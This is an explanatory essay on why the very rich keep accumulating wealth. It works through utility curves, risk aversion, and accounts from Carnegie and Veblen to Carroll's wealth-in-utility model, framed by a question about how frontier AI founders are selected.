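# Why the very rich keep accumulating wealth, and whether the selection of founders fills frontier AI leadership with people who never have enough

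## The puzzle: fortunes too large to consume

Most households save to spend later on a home, old age or their children. Many billionaires keep adding to their fortunes long after more money could change how they live. People have tried to explain this since the Gilded Age, the period of great industrial fortunes in the United States at the end of the nineteenth century. The question now has practical importance because a small number of founders, several of them billionaires, run companies that build the most capable AI models. According to one argument, the process by which founders reach these positions selects mainly people who never have enough. Judging that argument requires some understanding of why billionaires want more money.

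*Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (Carroll, 2000) illustrates the puzzle with Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, whose fortune the press then valued at $40 billion. At a 10% return, it earned $4 billion a year, so Gates had to spend over $10 million a day to avoid getting richer. That money had to go on goods and services with no resale value, such as dinners, jet fuel and staff wages. Buying paintings, estates, jewellery or sports teams only swaps one asset for another. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, spent about $100 million on a mansion in California. According to The American Prospect's *The rich. They’re just not like you and me*, that was about three weeks' return on his $16 billion fortune, and he could resell the house.

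Ten percent is a generous return, and Carroll's sum leaves out tax. Brookings' *Cheapskate Billionaires* gives a more cautious figure for Gates of about $6 million a day after tax. But fortunes have grown since then. Burleigh's *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (2026) reports that Musk's fortune passed $1 trillion for a second time in October 2026. At a return of only 5%, a fortune of that size earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. An owner who spent $1 million every day would still end the year $49.6 billion richer. Hiring people is the obvious way to spend money without buying anything that can be resold, and $50 billion would pay half a million servants $100,000 each. If prices rise by 2% a year, $20 billion of the return only preserves the fortune's buying power, but that still leaves $82 million a day to spend.

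*Billionaire Census 2026* (Imberg and Shaban, 2026), a count by the wealth-data company Altrata, found 3,795 billionaires in 2025, with $15.1 trillion between them. That is about one person in two million, Fortune (2026) calculated, holding a sum close to half of what the US economy produces in a year. The average fortune was $4 billion, but 29 people with more than $50 billion each pulled it up, and the median was nearer $2 billion. Even a fortune of $2 billion raises the puzzle, because at a 5% return it earns about $274,000 a day, and few people can consume that much.

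Billionaires also put little of their money into possessions. Imberg and Shaban report that real estate and luxury assets make up less than 2% of the average billionaire's portfolio, while stakes in companies make up 73%. A founder whose shares rise in price grows richer simply by not selling, and it takes effort to stop a fortune from growing. A growing fortune is therefore weak evidence that its owner craves more. Choices that require the owner to give up or risk something are better evidence, such as refusing a buyer's offer or staking a secure fortune on a new venture.

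### Marginal utility and the taste for risk

Economists describe the declining use of money with the idea of marginal utility, the extra value a person gets from one more unit of money or consumption. A hundred dollars buys a poor family a week's food and buys a billionaire nothing noticeable. The standard formula for this is

u(c) = c^(1−r) / (1−r)

where c is consumption, u is the value the person gets from it, and r is a number for how fast marginal utility falls. One more dollar is worth 1/c^r, so when consumption doubles, the worth of the next dollar stays the same at r = 0, halves at r = 1 and drops to a quarter at r = 2. At exactly r = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and economists use its limiting form, the natural logarithm of c.

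The differences become large over several doublings. The table shows the utility that each step adds, with $100,000 of yearly consumption as one unit. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the scale of utility is arbitrary.

| r | $100,000 to $200,000 | $200,000 to $400,000 | $400,000 to $800,000 | Everything beyond $800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | no limit |
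| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

At r = 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and each doubling of consumption adds twice as much utility as the one before. At r = 1, which is logarithmic utility, every doubling adds the same amount. Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, illustrates this with holdings instead of consumption, where going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. At r = 2, utility has a ceiling, and any amount of consumption beyond $800,000 a year adds no more than the step from $400,000 to $800,000 did. The oilman H. L. Hunt, at one time the richest man in the world, apparently saw consumption in roughly this way. Carroll quotes him as saying that "someone who has $200,000 a year is as well off as I am".

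The number r also measures caution, and in this use it is called relative risk aversion. If each extra dollar matters less than the last, losing a sum hurts more than winning the same sum pleases. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) infer in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that most people are averse to risking their wealth because its marginal utility diminishes rapidly.

Someone with $10 billion is offered a coin toss that would leave them with either $30 billion or $1 billion. Applying the formula to the fortune itself gives the toss's certainty equivalent, the sure sum this person would value equally. At r = 0 it is the plain average, $15.5 billion, so the person tosses the coin. At r = 1 it is about $5.5 billion, well below the $10 billion they already have, so they decline. At r = 2 it is $1.9 billion.

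A person with logarithmic utility, the middle case, never reaches a ceiling and would always like to be twice as rich. But they turn down a coin toss whose average payoff is 1.5 times their present fortune, and would refuse any toss that could ruin them completely, whatever the prize, because logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Wanting more without limit is therefore different from being willing to gamble everything. A person can also be willing to gamble everything for a limited goal. Suppose the owner of the $10 billion cares only about a project that costs $30 billion, and gets nothing from any smaller sum. This person should toss the coin, even though any money beyond $30 billion would be worthless to them.

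Utility has a ceiling only if r is above 1, and estimates for real people fall on both sides of 1 or right at it. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which British officials use to weigh future costs and benefits, assumes 1.0 and cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for publication bias, the tendency of some results to be published more easily than others, it found a mean of about 1 in economics and of 2 to 7 in finance. These estimates mostly describe ordinary consumers. Applying them to a person with ten thousand times as much money assumes that the curve keeps its shape all the way up, which nobody has checked.

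### Satiable and resource-hungry aims

A single curve also hides the fact that people want money for several things at once, so it helps to sort the aims instead of the people. An aim is satiable if some finite amount of resources can almost fully meet it. Eating well and living in comfort are satiable aims. An aim is resource-hungry if further resources keep serving it to a significant degree, however many the person already has. Endowing universities and settling another planet are resource-hungry aims, since there is always another laboratory to build or another ship to launch.

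The first term adapts "resource-satiable values," a phrase from Bostrom and colleagues' discussion of how a society might use the enormous wealth that machines far more intelligent than people could bring. They describe a planner who cares mostly about giving consumers cheap meat and only slightly about animal welfare. The planner allows factory farming while the country is poor but restricts it once the country is rich enough. The planner's values have not changed, but extra money now does little more for the goal of cheap meat, so the slight concern for animals decides the policy.

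Something similar could happen inside one person. Once a fortune has covered every aim that can be satisfied, the next billion will go to whatever aims can always use more money, even if they were never strong. A billionaire who looks consumed by some limitless purpose may care about it no more than a schoolteacher who shares it but has a mortgage to pay first. This is a reason to be careful about calling the billionaire greedy.

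Explanations of continued accumulation come down to four motives:

- Heirs: the owner saves so that children and later descendants can consume more.
- Status: the owner treats the fortune as a measure of standing against other people, and no fixed sum secures a rank while rivals grow richer too.
- Control: the owner keeps shares because they carry votes, and selling them means giving up a say over the company.
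- Mission: the owner has a goal in the world, such as settling Mars or making AI safe, for which wealth is a means.

Only some versions of these motives make people want ever more wealth. A founder who wants to keep control of one company may need no more than a majority of its votes, and a parent can decide that each child has enough. The motives are hard to tell apart because someone saving for heirs and someone seeking power can hold the same shares for the same forty years. In Carroll's model, people value wealth in itself or for what it brings, such as power and status, and Carroll deliberately does not choose among several of these motives.

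### An effect of wealth, or selection

Even if it were certain that billionaires want more money than other people, and keep wanting it for longer, two quite different histories could have produced that difference.

One is an effect of wealth, in which becoming rich changes what a person wants or does. New neighbours with bigger yachts might raise a person's idea of how much is enough. Or the person's wants might stay the same, and wealth might satisfy the ones that can be satisfied, leaving only the others to pursue, as in the planner's case. Carroll leans towards this second kind of effect. He opens with a well-known exchange in which F. Scott Fitzgerald tells Ernest Hemingway that the very rich are different, and Hemingway answers that they have more money. Carroll agrees with Fitzgerald that the rich do not behave like scaled-up versions of everyone else, but concludes that the rest of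 us would probably do as they do if we had their money.

The other history is selection, in which some kinds of people get through more often than others, so those who remain differ from the population. A founder who is content with $20 million sells the company at the first good offer and never becomes a billionaire. Selection can have a strong effect without changing anybody. If one person in a hundred had limitless aims, and such people were fifty times as likely as others to become billionaires, they would make up about a third of all billionaires. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a rare trait can become common among billionaires even though nearly everyone who has it stays poor or middle-class.

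Both processes may well operate together, but how much each contributes matters for AI companies. If wealth creates the appetite, replacing one founder with another achieves little, because the newcomer will acquire it too. If selection is responsible, a company that chose its leaders differently would get different people.

Comparing rich and poor people at one moment cannot separate the two explanations, since both predict the same gap. Separating them requires following the same people as their wealth changes. Research on risk aversion has faced the same problem. *Dynamic Estimates Of The Arrow-Pratt Absolute And Relative Risk Aversion Coefficients* (2022) reviews older work that compared different households at one moment, and criticizes the hidden assumptions those comparisons need. It contrasts them with a study by the economist Claudia Sahm, who asked people whether they would take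 risky jobs, some of which could cut their lifetime income by half or by three-quarters. Sahm found that changes in wealth had no effect on relative risk aversion. This is evidence against wealth affecting how cautious people are, but most of the people she studied were nowhere near having a billion dollars, and the finding leaves open whether great wealth changes what people want.

Lottery winners offer a cleaner test because a lottery does not select for ambition. If they start to want more after winning, wealth must be the cause. Heirs have fortunes closer in size to the ones in question. Imberg and Shaban class 62% of billionaires as self-made and 8% as having inherited everything, with the remaining 30% in between. If wealth itself makes people want more, the roughly 300 full heirs should want more as strongly as the roughly 2,350 self-made billionaires do, whereas if selection explains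 the desire, it should be stronger among the self-made. The comparison is imperfect because heirs share genes and a home with a parent who built a fortune, and because an heir who spends everything is no longer counted.

The best evidence would be a record of what founders wanted before they had any money, including founders who failed. Those who failed went through the same early filter as the billionaires but never became rich. If their aims are just as limitless, great wealth cannot be the cause.

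## 1889 to 1934: the first explanations, from Carnegie to Schumpeter

At least two Gilded Age magnates, Andrew Carnegie in steel and William Boyce Thompson in mining, promised themselves that they would retire at a certain level of wealth. Both reached it and kept working. The historian Frederic Cople Jaher reported this in 1980, in a study of American multimillionaires that Carroll quotes.

### The magnates on themselves

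Carnegie (1889), in *Wealth*, an essay for the North American Review, described a growing fortune as a by-product of running a large firm, whether or not the owner wants to get richer. The talent for organizing such a firm is rare, he argued, so it earns enormous rewards. A man who has it soon manages millions in capital, and even simple interest on those millions is more than he can sensibly spend. He also can't hold the firm at a comfortable size. "To stand still is impossible," Carnegie wrote, because a large company that fails to earn interest on its capital soon goes bankrupt.

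If Carnegie was right, a fortune should grow while its owner runs the firm and stop growing soon after he leaves. An owner who sold his firm and kept accumulating investments would be evidence against Carnegie's explanation. The explanation also doesn't show why owners keep their profits. Competition may force a firm to make profits, but the owner could still give away his share every year.

Carnegie thought a rich man should give away his surplus while he lived, rather than leave it to his family or to the public at his death. In his view, a man who left behind millions he could have given away "dies disgraced". He made an exception for capital tied up in a business, which would excuse much of what billionaires hold today, since most of their money is in company stakes. Carnegie largely kept to his own rule. The public guessed he had left about $500 million, but according to American Heritage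 his estate came to $22.9 million, and he had given away 90% of his wealth.

Carnegie had little respect for saving for heirs. He wrote that large inheritances usually harm the children who receive them and that parents leave such fortunes out of family pride, which makes the motive look more like status than affection. He wanted the state to take at least half of a millionaire's estate and didn't expect this to discourage anyone from getting rich. If people accumulated wealth mainly to provide for heirs, such a tax should change how much they save, although a parent determined to leave a fixed sum might save more rather than less.

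Other magnates talked about power. Carroll takes several of their remarks from Jaher. The financier James Stillman said, "'Twasn't the money we were after, 'twas the power." Cornelius Vanderbilt, who made his fortune in shipping and railroads, warned that anyone who gives away the surplus gives away the control. Rogers, an associate of John D. Rockefeller, said the partners in Standard Oil had made profit a religion, which Rockefeller had taught them. Jaher concluded that making and keeping money, with no nobler purpose, was a powerful force in these men's lives.

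Such remarks are weak evidence. The speakers had reputations to protect, and Carroll is especially sceptical of those who said they had grown rich in order to do good, though he grants that some did found universities and foundations. People can also be wrong about their own motives. A historian of multimillionaires picks a few memorable lines from people who all became multimillionaires, so the book would leave out anyone who promised himself to stop at a modest sum and did.

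The broken promises are more informative than the sayings because we can compare what a man planned with what he did. But the comparison doesn't explain why Carnegie broke his promise. Wealth may have raised the amount he considered enough, he may have misjudged himself from the start, or, as his essay implies, he may have found that a steel company has no convenient stopping point.

### Rank, duty and the distant future

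The economist Thorstein Veblen, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), explained accumulation without relying on what rich people said about it. He accepted that the poor work to live, but argued that people accumulate wealth far beyond their needs because it brings honour, not because they wish to consume more. Veblen supposed that property began as trophies from raids, including captive women, and that wealth replaced trophies as proof of success once industry replaced raiding. This history is largely conjecture, but his account of modern behaviour does not depend on it.

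In that account, people judge their wealth by comparing it with that of others in their class. They need about as much as those others to feel at ease, and they enjoy having more. But they soon get used to a new level of wealth. It then pleases them hardly more than the old one did, and they start the next comparison from there. People below the standard of their class are chronically dissatisfied, and people above it strain to widen the gap. General prosperity doesn't relieve this, because if ten rivals all double their fortunes, each has the same rank as before.

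Veblen's theory predicts that people's efforts rise and fall with their rivals' fortunes, and that the same person would settle for less in a poorer circle. People who kept accumulating in secret, or who did not mind when a rival overtook them, would be evidence against it. Veblen allowed for other motives, including comfort, security, power and a dislike of wasted effort that he called the instinct of workmanship. But he argued that where property is private, this instinct turns into a wish to outdo others in wealth. That makes the theory hard to refute, because a founder who says she loves the work can still count as a competitor. Veblen was describing the "normal, average individual" and thought that getting richer raises a person's idea of enough, so he did not need selection to explain why the rich keep accumulating.

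In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1905) denied that ordinary people want more and more money. He gave the example of a farm worker who mowed 2½ acres a day at 1 mark an acre. When his employer raised the rate to 1¼ marks, the man could have mowed 3 acres and earned 3¾ marks. Instead he mowed 2 acres and earned his usual 2½ marks. His desire for money had a limit, and Weber thought this attitude had been normal before capitalism.

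Greedy people had always existed. Weber cited Jacob Fugger, the sixteenth-century banker, who refused to retire because he wanted to make money as long as he could. Weber argued that modern capitalism added the belief that a person has a duty to increase his capital. He traced this belief to the Puritans, who condemned the pursuit of riches for their own sake but honoured success in one's work as a sign of God's blessing. They regarded a rich man as the trustee of goods that belonged to God, so he worked hard but saved the proceeds instead of spending them on pleasure. The religious belief later faded, but the habit survived, and Weber observed that in the United States the pursuit of wealth often became like a sport.

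Weber thought businessmen were never satisfied because continuous work had become a necessary part of their lives. They might say that they were providing for their children and grandchildren, but the easygoing merchants of earlier times had children too, so that motive could not explain why the two groups differed. His typical entrepreneur avoids display and gets nothing from his wealth except the sense of having done his job well. Carroll's model keeps Weber's idea that wealth can be an end in itself but does not require the sense of duty.

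Weber and Veblen predict different things here. Weber's entrepreneur lives plainly, reinvests his profits and would do so even if nobody were watching. Founders who used their first fortune to buy an estate and a title would count against Weber, and he knew that many German business families had done so. He called it a product of "later decadence" and said it was not typical of the real leaders. This makes his theory harder to test, since any showy founder can be dismissed as atypical.

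Weber also came close to a selection argument. He described textile merchants who worked five or six hours a day and spent much of the rest in the tavern, until a young man from one of their families began to supervise the weavers closely, cut prices and reinvest all his profits. Competitors who did not follow him had to close. In several cases Weber knew of, the newcomer had started with a few thousand borrowed from relatives, so great wealth had not created his drive. But Weber pointed out that selection can only spread an attitude that already exists, so its origin still needs explaining. Competition also selects for what people do, whatever their reasons, so a merchant who reinvests because he fears bankruptcy survives just as well as one who reinvests out of duty.

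The economist John Maynard Keynes asked what would happen to the same restlessness when everyone was rich. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) predicted that living standards in the leading countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century. He divided needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever other people have, and relative ones, which we satisfy only by feeling superior to others. He thought absolute needs could soon be met, but relative needs might be insatiable, for the reason Veblen had given.

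Keynes also distinguished loving money as a means to "the enjoyments and realities of life" from loving it as a possession. He called the second a "somewhat disgusting morbidity" that society tolerated because it helped capital to grow, and would have to tolerate for at least another hundred years. He attributed it to a trait he called purposiveness, caring more about the remote results of an action than about the action itself. In his example, a purposive man loves his cat's kittens rather than his cat, and the kittens' kittens rather than the kittens. Keynes also cited a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno* in which a tailor comes to collect £2,000 and the debtor offers to double the sum if the tailor waits another year. The tailor agrees, as he does every year, so he will never be paid.

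Keynes expected most people to turn to other things once their absolute needs were met, while the most purposive would keep chasing wealth unless they found a substitute. If nearly everyone in a rich society kept striving for money they had no use for, that would be evidence against him, unless rivalry explained it. His example of the tailor also suggests a test for people who say they are accumulating for a mission, which is whether they eventually spend the money on it. An owner who always finds it better to wait and have twice as much next year behaves just like the tailor, even if the plan to spend it is sincere.

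### Schumpeter's three motives

Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, gave the fullest of these early accounts in *The Theory of Economic Development*, which appeared in German in 1911 and in English in 1934. He began with an imaginary economy that repeats itself year after year, which he called the circular flow. Its farmers and shopkeepers follow familiar routines, and we can reasonably say that they work to satisfy their wants. An entrepreneur breaks the routine by putting labour and materials to a new use. Schumpeter applied the word to people only while they are doing this, so founders who settle down to run the business they have built become managers like any others.

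Schumpeter argued that ordinary wants cannot explain what entrepreneurs do. He used "want" only for desires that a person can satisfy by consuming goods, because if every impulse is a want, then "people act to satisfy their wants" is true by definition and explains nothing. Wants in his sense obey Gossen's law, an early statement of diminishing marginal utility, so an entrepreneur who worked for consumption should soon reach the point where more money is not worth more effort. Yet he observed that typical entrepreneurs retire only when their strength runs out.

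This argument depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. Suppose a founder's consumption rises from $100,000 to $10 million a year, and an hour of the founder's work also earns a hundred times as much. With logarithmic utility (r = 1), an extra dollar is worth a hundredth of what it was, so an hour of work is worth as much to the founder as before, and under Gossen's law the founder has no reason to stop. At r = 2, an extra dollar is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it was, so the hour is worth a hundredth as much and stopping makes sense. Schumpeter's argument therefore requires r to be above 1, or hourly earnings to grow more slowly than consumption. He also argued that expensive pleasures take leisure, which entrepreneurs don't leave themselves, and this second argument does not depend on r.

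His claim about retirement rests on general experience, without figures. A founder who sold early and spent the next forty years sailing would probably not have struck him as a typical entrepreneur. Schumpeter himself conceded that he had not proved that the wish to consume plays no part. But he thought that other motives mattered more, and he described three:

- The first is "the dream and the will to found a private kingdom", usually with a dynasty to inherit it. Business success is the nearest thing to medieval lordship that a modern person can achieve, and it appeals most to people with no other route to social distinction.
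- The will to conquer is the wish to fight, to win and to prove oneself superior. Money matters mainly as a sign of victory. The oilman H. L. Hunt, whom Carroll quotes, called it "just a way of keeping score".
- The joy of creating is pleasure in getting things done and using one's ingenuity. People with this motive look for difficulties and make changes for the sake of change.

The table lists these alongside the motives of providing for heirs, status, control and mission, with the behaviour we would expect from each.

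| Schumpeter's motive | Closest match | Expected behaviour | Behaviour that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private kingdom | Control, and heirs if the founder wants a dynasty | Refuses a high price if selling means giving up command | Sells control readily to the highest bidder |
| Will to conquer | Status | Watches rivals closely and looks for a new contest after winning | Does not mind when a rival pulls ahead |
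| Joy of creating | Mission, in part | Leaves a finished business to start something difficult | Settles into running a safe, established firm |

The matches are loose. Founding a dynasty is different from providing for children, who might have more to spend if the founder sold the company and spread the money over many investments. The joy of creating is even less like a mission. A founder whose mission is to settle Mars should be glad if a competitor gets there first and should step aside for a better manager, but one who loves building rockets would regret both. None of Schumpeter's three motives quite covers someone who wants a particular result and does not care who achieves it.

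Not all three motives require an ever larger fortune. Schumpeter thought private property was essential only to the first. Money is a convenient measure of victory because it is exact and does not depend on anyone's opinion, but in principle a society could reward conquest and creation in other ways. A founder might therefore never be satisfied and still have little interest in being rich.

Schumpeter also gave reasons to think entrepreneurs are unusual before they succeed. They have to act on guesses, overcome their own habits and face down the people their venture threatens. He compared this ability to singing, which almost everyone can do but very few can do like Caruso. In his theory, the typical entrepreneur starts out in debt because he has to borrow before he can build, so having a great fortune cannot be what first drives him. This supports the selection explanation, but mainly selection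 for ability and strength of will. Schumpeter attributed his three motives to entrepreneurs without showing that these motives are stronger in them than in other people. He also told readers who distrusted psychology that they could skip the passage on motives, because none of his economic conclusions depended on it.

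## 1954 to 2000: saving for oneself, for heirs, or for wealth itself

Veblen, Weber and Schumpeter described why people accumulate wealth, but none of them offered a way to calculate how much a given person would save. The economist Franco Modigliani and his graduate student Richard Brumberg worked one out in the early 1950s and published the first part in 1954. Their life-cycle model holds that people save to spend later in their own lives. It became the standard account of saving, but it fits the very rich badly. Carroll tested both this model and the theory that people save for their descendants on the very rich, and rejected both in favour of a model in which people value wealth itself.

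### Saving for oneself

*Life Cycle, Individual Thrift and the Wealth of Nations*, Modigliani's 1985 Nobel lecture, sets out the simplest version of the life-cycle model. A person earns the same income every year until retirement and nothing afterwards. She wants to consume the same amount every year, receives no interest and leaves nothing behind. Suppose she works for 40 years at $100,000 a year and then lives for 10 years in retirement. Her $4 million of earnings has to cover 50 years, so she consumes $80,000 a year and saves $20,000 a year while working. She retires with $800,000 and spends it all by the time she dies.

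In a country full of such people, with no economic growth, total wealth would be five times yearly income, or half the number of years spent in retirement. This was close to estimates for the United States at the time, so Modigliani could account for nearly all American wealth without inheritance. Deaton (2005), in *Franco Modigliani and the life-cycle theory of consumption*, recalls explaining this to scientists who had always supposed that families like the Rothschilds and Rockefellers accumulated a society's wealth and left it to their heirs.

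In this model, someone who earns a hundred times as much saves the same share of income, retires with $80 million and also dies with nothing. *Do the Rich Save More?* (Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, 2004) tested this prediction against three sets of American household data and found that people with higher incomes save a larger share of their income.

Old people in general also spend their wealth more slowly than the simple model implies. Modigliani accepted this and attributed much of it to people not knowing when they will die. Someone who may die at 75 or at 95 has to keep money for the later date, and usually dies with some of it unspent. He also thought that surveys make old people's spending look slower than it is. Richer people live longer, so the oldest people in a survey tend to be those who were already richer than others their age, and poor old people often move in with relatives and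 drop out of the sample. According to Deaton, Modigliani also complained that retired people count their whole pension as income when part of it is their own savings coming back to them.

These defences may be enough for ordinary households. Carroll tested whether they could also explain the wealth of the richest, using the Survey of Consumer Finances, a US survey that includes a few hundred very wealthy households each time. He compared it with a life-cycle simulation that included realistic uncertainty. The simulation came close to the average wealth of real households, but only because it gave the median household too much and the richest 1% far too little, and the two errors cancelled out. Carroll then made the simulated savers more patient by cutting the rate at which they discounted the future from 3% a year to zero, so that they cared as much about a meal at 80 as about one today.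 They accumulated more, but still far less than the real top 1%.

Annuities offered another test, because they pay an income for life and so suit someone who wants to spend everything but doesn't know when they will die. Carroll counted Social Security and the value of people's homes as annuities, and found that the average household over 65 held about 55% of its wealth in this form, compared with 10% for the richest 1%. He called this suggestive but not conclusive, because there are other reasons to avoid annuities. Insurers may offer poor terms, since people who expect to live long are keener to buy, and a person may want cash for an enormous medical bill.

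Even if nobody could buy an annuity, people who save only for themselves should be spending down their wealth fairly quickly by the age of about 80. In four surveys between 1983 and 1995, the wealth of the top 1% stopped or nearly stopped growing at around 65 but did not noticeably fall afterwards. Carroll was comparing different people at different ages, so the longer lives of the rich, which Modigliani had pointed out, could hide some decline. But neither a long life nor illness gives anyone a reason to hold billions, because neither could require that much money.

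### Saving for heirs

The obvious repair is to let people care about their children. In the dynastic model, which the economist Robert Barro proposed in 1974, a person chooses how much to consume so as to maximize

U(C₀) + βU(C₁) + β²U(C₂) + …

C₀ is what the person consumes over a whole lifetime, C₁ is what the next generation consumes, and so on. β is the weight that each generation gives to the next one's welfare compared with its own. Each generation starts with what its parents left, plus the return on it, plus its own earnings:

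W₁ = R(W₀ − C₀) + Y₁

where W is wealth, Y is earnings and R is the amount to which one dollar grows in a generation. The parent plans as if the family were one person who lived for ever.

A parent of this kind leaves money where it does the most good. For example, a father has $10 million and cares as much about his children's consumption as his own. His only daughter will earn $2 million in her life. If we ignore investment returns and grandchildren, the family does best when father and daughter each consume $6 million, so he leaves her $4 million. If she were going to earn $8 million, he would leave her only $1 million. If he had two children, one earning $2 million and the other $8 million, he would leave $4 million to the poorer one and nothing to the richer one. With no children, he would spend the whole $10 million himself.

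Caring about descendants makes a fortune grow only if β is higher than 1/R. If β equals 1/R, the parent wants every generation to consume the same amount, so a family living off its fortune spends the return and hands on the original sum. A family with Gates's fortune would struggle to spend that much. At 5% a year, a dollar becomes about $4.30 in 30 years, so a parent who gives the next generation's welfare even a quarter of the weight of his own will let the fortune grow.

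Some families behave like dynasties. On the 1995 Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, Carroll counted at least 11 households descended from Pierre du Pont, who died in 1817. But he found nobody on the list whose money came from Robert Morris, reputedly the richest American at the time of the Revolution. And a large inheritance doesn't prove that the person saved in order to leave it, because someone who accumulates wealth for another reason also leaves a fortune.

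Few wealthy people said they were saving for heirs. The designers of the 1995 survey questioned eight wealthy people, mostly in their fifties, about their reasons for saving, and in three hours none of them mentioned leaving an inheritance. In the 1992 survey, people were asked to list their five most important reasons for saving. Of 652 households in the richest 1%, 2% put inheritance first and 4% listed it at all. In the whole sample, 3% put it first and 5% listed it, and the differences were not statistically significant.

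Modigliani cites a 1962 survey with a very different result. Only 3% of all respondents said they were saving to leave an estate to their family, but a third of the wealthiest class, those with at least half a million dollars, did. The two surveys used different questions and different definitions of wealthy, and either might explain the difference. Perhaps attitudes also changed in thirty years. Carroll's 2% is weak support for the claim that rich people hardly think about heirs, especially for billionaires, who are much richer than nearly everyone in the top 1%.

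The behaviour of people without children is more telling, because it doesn't depend on what anyone says about motives. A dynastic model predicts that they will spend their fortunes. In the 1992 and 1995 surveys, however, no wealthy old person without children reported usually spending more than their income, or having done so in the past year. Among those with children, 5% reported usually doing so and 23% reported having done so in the past year. Carroll points out that some of the parents' spending may have been gifts to their children, but that doesn't explain why people without children didn't spend more than their income.

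These figures are based on few childless people. Only about a tenth of elderly couples have no children, and even after combining four surveys, Carroll had too few wealthy childless couples to trace how their wealth changed with age. If such a group had 30 people, for example, and 5% of all people like them overspent, the survey would find no overspenders about one time in five. Estate-tax records for Americans who died in 1982 offer some support, however. From a study of these records by Gerald Auten and David Joulfaian, Carroll calculated that people with and without children had almost the same average wealth.

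Parents don't seem to favour poorer children either. The economist Mark Wilhelm found that in about 80% of cases they left their children roughly equal amounts. This counts against Barro's version of the theory. In a looser version, which economists call the joy of giving, parents enjoy leaving a bequest whatever their children need, and they might well divide it equally to avoid a quarrel. Neither version can explain why people without children are just as rich.

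### Valuing wealth itself

Carroll proposed that unspent wealth has a value of its own. In his simplest version, a person has lifetime wealth w, consumes an amount c and keeps the rest, s = w − c. The person maximizes u(c) + v(s), where

u(c) = c^(1−r) / (1−r)

v(s) = (s + g)^(1−a) / (1−a)

The first formula is the usual one for consumption, in which r measures how fast marginal utility falls. In the second, a measures how fast the marginal utility of wealth falls. Because the constant g is positive, the first dollar saved has only limited value, so a poor person may sensibly save nothing. The crucial assumption is that a is smaller than r. The value of an extra dollar then falls more slowly as savings grow than as spending grows.

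Carroll solved the case r = 2, a = 1 and g = 1. Since a = 1 calls for the logarithm, the person chooses c to maximize

−1/c + ln(1 + w − c)

At the best choice, the last dollar is worth the same in both uses. This is the first-order condition:

1/c² = 1/(1 + w − c)

Turning both sides upside down gives c² = 1 + w − c, a quadratic equation whose positive solution is

c = (−1 + √(1 + 4(1 + w))) / 2

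At w = 1 the formula gives c = 1, so the person spends everything. Below that it gives more than the person has, and since Carroll doesn't allow anyone to die in debt, they again spend it all. Above w = 1 they keep some. For example, at w = 11 the square root is 7, so c is 3 and the person keeps 8.

One unit of wealth can stand for any sum, and in this table it is $2 million over a lifetime. The last column divides v by 100, so the person cares about wealth only a hundredth as much.

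| Lifetime wealth (w) | In dollars | Spent | Share kept | Share kept if v is 100 times weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $2 million | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | $22 million | $6 million | 73% | 2% |
| 109 | $218 million | $20 million | 91% | 39% |
| 10,099 | $20.2 billion | $200 million | 99% | 91% |

A mild attachment to wealth therefore eventually has the same effect as a strong one. By the time someone has consumed $200 million, another dollar of consumption is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it was at $2 million, because its value falls with the square of the amount consumed, while the value of another dollar of wealth falls only in proportion to the amount kept. In the terms used earlier, consumption is a satiable aim in this model and wealth is a resource-hungry one. Carroll concluded that we needn't assume "towering and obsessive greed" to explain why rich people keep accumulating,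 though he added that we can't always rule it out.

Everyone in the model has the same tastes, and the rich save more only because they are richer. But the model doesn't rule out selection. If some people were a hundred times more attached to wealth than others, they would keep 91% of a $218 million fortune while the others kept 39%, and after some decades they would be over-represented among the richest. Carroll's evidence fits both explanations, since he had no measure of what his subjects wanted before they were rich.

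The model also implies that great wealth makes people less cautious. Relative risk aversion with respect to total wealth is 2 for anyone below the threshold and 2w / (c(2c + 1)) for anyone above it. That formula gives two-thirds just above the threshold, 1.05 for the person with $22 million, and almost exactly 1 for the one with $20.2 billion. This fits Sahm's finding that changes in wealth didn't alter people's relative risk aversion, provided that most of the people she studied were below the threshold.

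With a relative risk aversion of 1, the owner of $10 billion would still decline the coin toss between $30 billion and $1 billion. So people in the model never stop accumulating and would never stake everything they have.

Carroll used the same equations to estimate the effect of a tax on bequests. If the rate rose from 40% to 80%, people would need about $4.5 million instead of $2.6 million before they left anything. But someone with $218 million would consume only about $0.3 million more over a lifetime, and the difference would be even smaller relative to a billionaire's fortune. This is consistent with Carnegie's earlier claim that heavy death duties would not discourage anyone from getting rich. However, the result depends on the logarithm, and with a different value of a, the tax could change saving by the very rich much more.

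### Many motives, one pattern of saving

The economist Joan Robinson complained in 1962 that utility maximization was "a metaphysical concept of impregnable circularity". Economists assume that people do whatever gives them the most utility, then infer what gives them utility from what they do. Carroll's model looks open to the same complaint, since he saw that rich people keep their wealth and proposed that they like having it.

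Carroll accepted the objection and concluded that a new utility function needs some support besides the facts it was built to fit. He pointed out that people as rich as Gates find it hard to spend their fortunes on consumption, which makes it plausible that consumption loses its appeal. For the other half of the model, that unspent wealth keeps its appeal, he relied mainly on what magnates and their observers have said about money, which is poor evidence.

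A better answer to Robinson would be a prediction that Carroll had not built into the model, and the model makes one, that risk aversion falls as wealth rises. Francis (2008), in *Wealth and the Capitalist Spirit*, notes that wealthy Americans hold much riskier portfolios than other people. She suggests that falling risk aversion may also be why entrepreneurs keep most of their money in their own company even though they already draw a salary from it. Both patterns fit the prediction, but they may have causes unrelated to the model. People who take large risks and win become rich, so the risk-taking could explain the wealth, and founders may keep their shares for the voting rights.

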